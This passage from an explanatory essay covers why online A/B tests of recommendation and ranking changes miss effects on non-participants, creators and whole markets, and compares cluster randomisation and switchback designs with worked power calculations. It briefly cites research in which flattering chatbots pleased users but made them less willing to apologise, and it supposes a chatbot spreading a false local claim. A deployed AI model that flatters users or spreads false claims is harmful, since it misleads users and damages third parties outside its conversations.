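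This matters for the AI systems at YouTube and Kuaishou because many of their proposals change the models that rank videos. Suppose an AI proposes a ranking rule that would raise the share of clickbait from 10% to 20% of recommendations if launched to everyone. During the test, both versions learn from the clicks of both groups of users. As a result, clickbait rises to 14% in the old version and reaches only 17% in the new one. The test shows a difference of 3 percentage points instead of 10, so the rule might pass a guardrail that it would fail after a launch. The AI's record then contains evidence that the rule does little harm. The next test may also start from a worse baseline, since a rollback doesn't undo what the control group's model has learned.

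If the company runs 100 tests on one pool of data, each model also learns from data produced by the other 99 changes, so a proposal may look good because of another proposal's data.

Shared data can also make a new model look worse than it is. In *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, Zheng and Zhao (2025) argue that tests usually favour the old model because it produces most of the data from which both models learn. They describe a new thumbnail format at Roblox, the games platform where they work. It had no significant effect in tests before either phase of its launch, but seemed to bring gains after both. They don't give the size of these gains or explain how they ruled out other causes. If tests can miss delayed gains in this way, they can also miss delayed harm.

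The company could train each version only on data from its own users, but a small group may not provide enough. Brennan and colleagues describe a partial solution, in which two equal groups each have their own data and the remaining users are left out of the comparison. Both versions still have less data than they would after a launch, and this may hurt one more than the other. Zheng and Zhao add that separate training can be too expensive for a large service.

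### People in neither group

A company assigns only its own users to test groups, and often only those on one side of an exchange. Suppose an AI changes a writing tool so that salespeople get more replies. The test measures the salespeople's success but not whether their messages misled the recipients or wasted their time. Flattering chatbots can also affect people outside the test. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, users liked the flattering replies about a quarrel but became less willing to apologise to the other person involved, who had no chance to rate the chatbot.

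If the recipients have accounts, the company can link each complaint to the sender's version of the product rather than the recipient's. In the unwanted-messages example, this would have shown that senders in the treatment group caused twice as many complaints as those in the control group. People without accounts need another way to complain, such as a link in the message that doesn't require an account.

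When a video service assigns viewers to the two groups in a test, creators are also outside both. Suppose a new ranking rule stops recommending small channels. In a test on 1% of viewers, each small channel loses about 1% of its recommended views, which its owner won't notice. After a full launch, it loses all of them, and the owner may give up. The company can predict the immediate loss by comparing each channel's views in the two groups, but it can't predict how owners will respond. Those responses also affect viewers. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) mentions that LinkedIn has observed viewers' feedback changing what creators do.

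### Why people stay on platforms they wish didn't exist

A popular product can also harm people who don't use it, because they miss out on what everyone else is doing. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) studied this effect with TikTok and Instagram, using experiments that gave college students financial incentives to answer honestly. According to Brookings' *Product market traps in social media* (2026), more than 1,000 US students took part, and they were willing to pay for a four-week shutdown of the platforms on their campus.

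Donaldson (2026), in *How do social media platforms trap users in networks*, reports that students wanted to be paid $59 to quit TikTok alone but would pay $28 to have it shut down for everyone. The Hamilton Project (2026), part of Brookings, gives different amounts in a chart adapted from the published paper, so the pattern is more certain than the exact figures.

If Donaldson's figures are taken at face value, a student without TikTok is $87 worse off when the other students still have it than when nobody does. Being on TikTok along with everyone else is worth $59 more to a student than being the only one off it, but $28 less than having nobody on it, and the two differences add up to $87. When researchers asked students why they used a product they wished would disappear, the most common answer was fear of missing out. Others mentioned entertainment, information and addiction.

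The standard way of measuring consumers' benefit assumes that everyone else's behaviour stays the same. Students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok, so by this measure TikTok makes them better off. When Bursztyn and colleagues included the harm to non-users, the estimated benefit of both TikTok and Instagram became negative.

An A/B test that took TikTok away from a random 1% of students would have the same fault as the standard measure. Those students would lose touch with friends who were still using it, and the test would suggest that TikTok was good for them. A test could also favour features that make it more painful to be off the app. Suppose an AI proposes moving all event invitations into the app. Users may open it more often because they would otherwise miss the events, and the company would count this as a success.

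The study covers college students, whose social lives may depend on these platforms more than other people's do. A four-week shutdown is also easier to accept than a permanent one. The results therefore don't establish that most adults would want TikTok to disappear, but they show that continued use of a product is weak evidence that its users are glad it exists.

### Effects that appear only at full scale

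Some harm doesn't exist until many people have the new version. Suppose a new ranking model favours exaggerated titles. A creator who uses them gets 20% more views from people with the new model, but loses 5% of all views because regular viewers dislike them. If a share s of viewers has the new model, the creator's total views change by

20% × s − 5%

| Share of viewers with the new model | Change in views from exaggerating |
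|---|---|
| 10% | −3% |
| 25% | 0% |
| 50% | +5% |
| 100% | +15% |

When a test covers only 10% of viewers, creators have no reason to exaggerate their titles, so the company sees no problem. Creators may start exaggerating when the test covers half of viewers, because they then benefit from it, but viewers in both groups see the same titles. The experience gets worse for both groups, so comparing them still doesn't reveal the decline.

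Zheng and Zhao recommend comparing the measured effect at several stages of the ramp-up, including an even split, to see whether it grows as more people get the change. This comparison can reveal effects that are stronger in the treatment group. For the exaggerated titles, the company would also have to track titles across the whole service, where it can't easily separate the new model's effect from other trends.

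A chatbot's effect on beliefs can also depend on how many people use it. If it tells 1% of a town's residents the same false claim about a local vote, their neighbours may correct them. If it tells everyone, fewer people are left who know the claim is false. Even when the claim is true, people who all get their arguments from one chatbot may lose the benefit of hearing different ones. A comparison of individual users could show that each answer was clear and helpful but miss this loss of variety across the town.

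### Assigning whole towns

A company can capture more of these effects by using *cluster randomisation*, which means assigning whole groups of people who affect each other to the same version. If each town had its own supply of discounted items, the company could introduce the new start screen in some towns and keep the old one in the others. The items would sell out in every town, and the test would correctly find no gain.

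Many markets lack the clear borders that towns have, so Airbnb used browsing data to group homes into clusters. Software described each home with 16 numbers, chosen so that homes that guests viewed in the same session had similar numbers, and then repeatedly split the homes into smaller clusters of similar ones. The test used clusters of up to 1,000 homes. Holtz and colleagues prove that, in their model, clusters can't make the bias worse if all the effects on other people have the same sign, though badly chosen clusters do little to reduce it. The proof doesn't cover changes that raise demand for some sellers and lower it for others, as many pricing algorithms do.

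The main cost is a loss of power. People in the same town resemble each other, so 1,000 users in one town provide less information than 1,000 users from all over the country. The *design effect* is the factor by which this increases the number of users a test needs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of users per cluster, and ICC, the *intraclass correlation*, is the share of the outcome's variance that lies between clusters.

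Suppose the app's million users live in 1,000 towns, with 1,000 users in each. On average 5% of users buy something in a given week, and the rate in a town typically differs from this by 1 percentage point. The variance between towns is 0.01² = 0.0001 and the total variance is 0.0475, so the ICC is about 0.0021. The design effect is then

1 + 999 × 0.0021 ≈ 3.1

To detect a 5% rise in buyers, the company needs about 377,000 users per group instead of 121,600. The app has enough users for this, but not enough to detect much smaller effects or rare harm.

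Larger clusters keep more of the interference within a single cluster but reduce power further. If the company assigned 20 regions of 50,000 users each, and buying rates differed as much between regions as between towns, the design effect would be about 106. The test could then reliably detect only changes of about 25% or more in the number of buyers. At Airbnb, the clustered test had three times as many homes as the ordinary one but almost the same standard error, which implies a design effect of between 2 and 3.

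### Switching a whole market back and forth

In a *switchback test*, software randomly picks one version for the whole market in each period, such as an hour or a day. Users don't compete with people who have a different version, so the 1,000 items again show no gain.

Each period counts as roughly one observation, however many purchases it contains. *Choosing Online Experiment Designs under Interference in Ads, Recommendations, and Member-Experience Systems* (2026) makes the general point that power depends on the length of the test and the number of units the company assigns, so having many rows of data isn't enough. If the app's daily sales vary by 3% for other reasons, a 14-day test with seven days on each version has a standard error of 3% × √(2/7), or about 1.6%. The test can reliably detect only changes in sales of about 4.5% or more, even if the app records millions of sales.

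A switchback also gives misleading results if one period affects the next, which statisticians call *carryover*. The method suits ride-hailing, where most people need a car within minutes, better than Airbnb, where guests may search for weeks. Someone who sees a high fee on Monday and a lower one on Tuesday may book on Tuesday. The high fee would then seem to drive away more guests than a permanent one would. Longer periods reduce this problem, but they leave fewer observations. Frequent changes to the app may also confuse users.

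### What clusters and switchbacks still miss

Neither design is good at detecting slow changes in what people publish or believe. Creators won't adopt a new style for a single day, and they rarely make videos for a single town. To measure such effects, a company might have to launch a change for months in every country that shares a language, leaving it only a few groups to compare. Such a test would also expose many people to a change that might be harmful.

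Even a test on whole countries measures only what the company records, and the company's logs contain little about people who don't use the product. The company could survey randomly chosen residents of the treatment and control towns, including people who have never installed the app. It could ask whether they feel left out or get unwanted messages, and whether they would rather everyone in town had the new version or nobody did.
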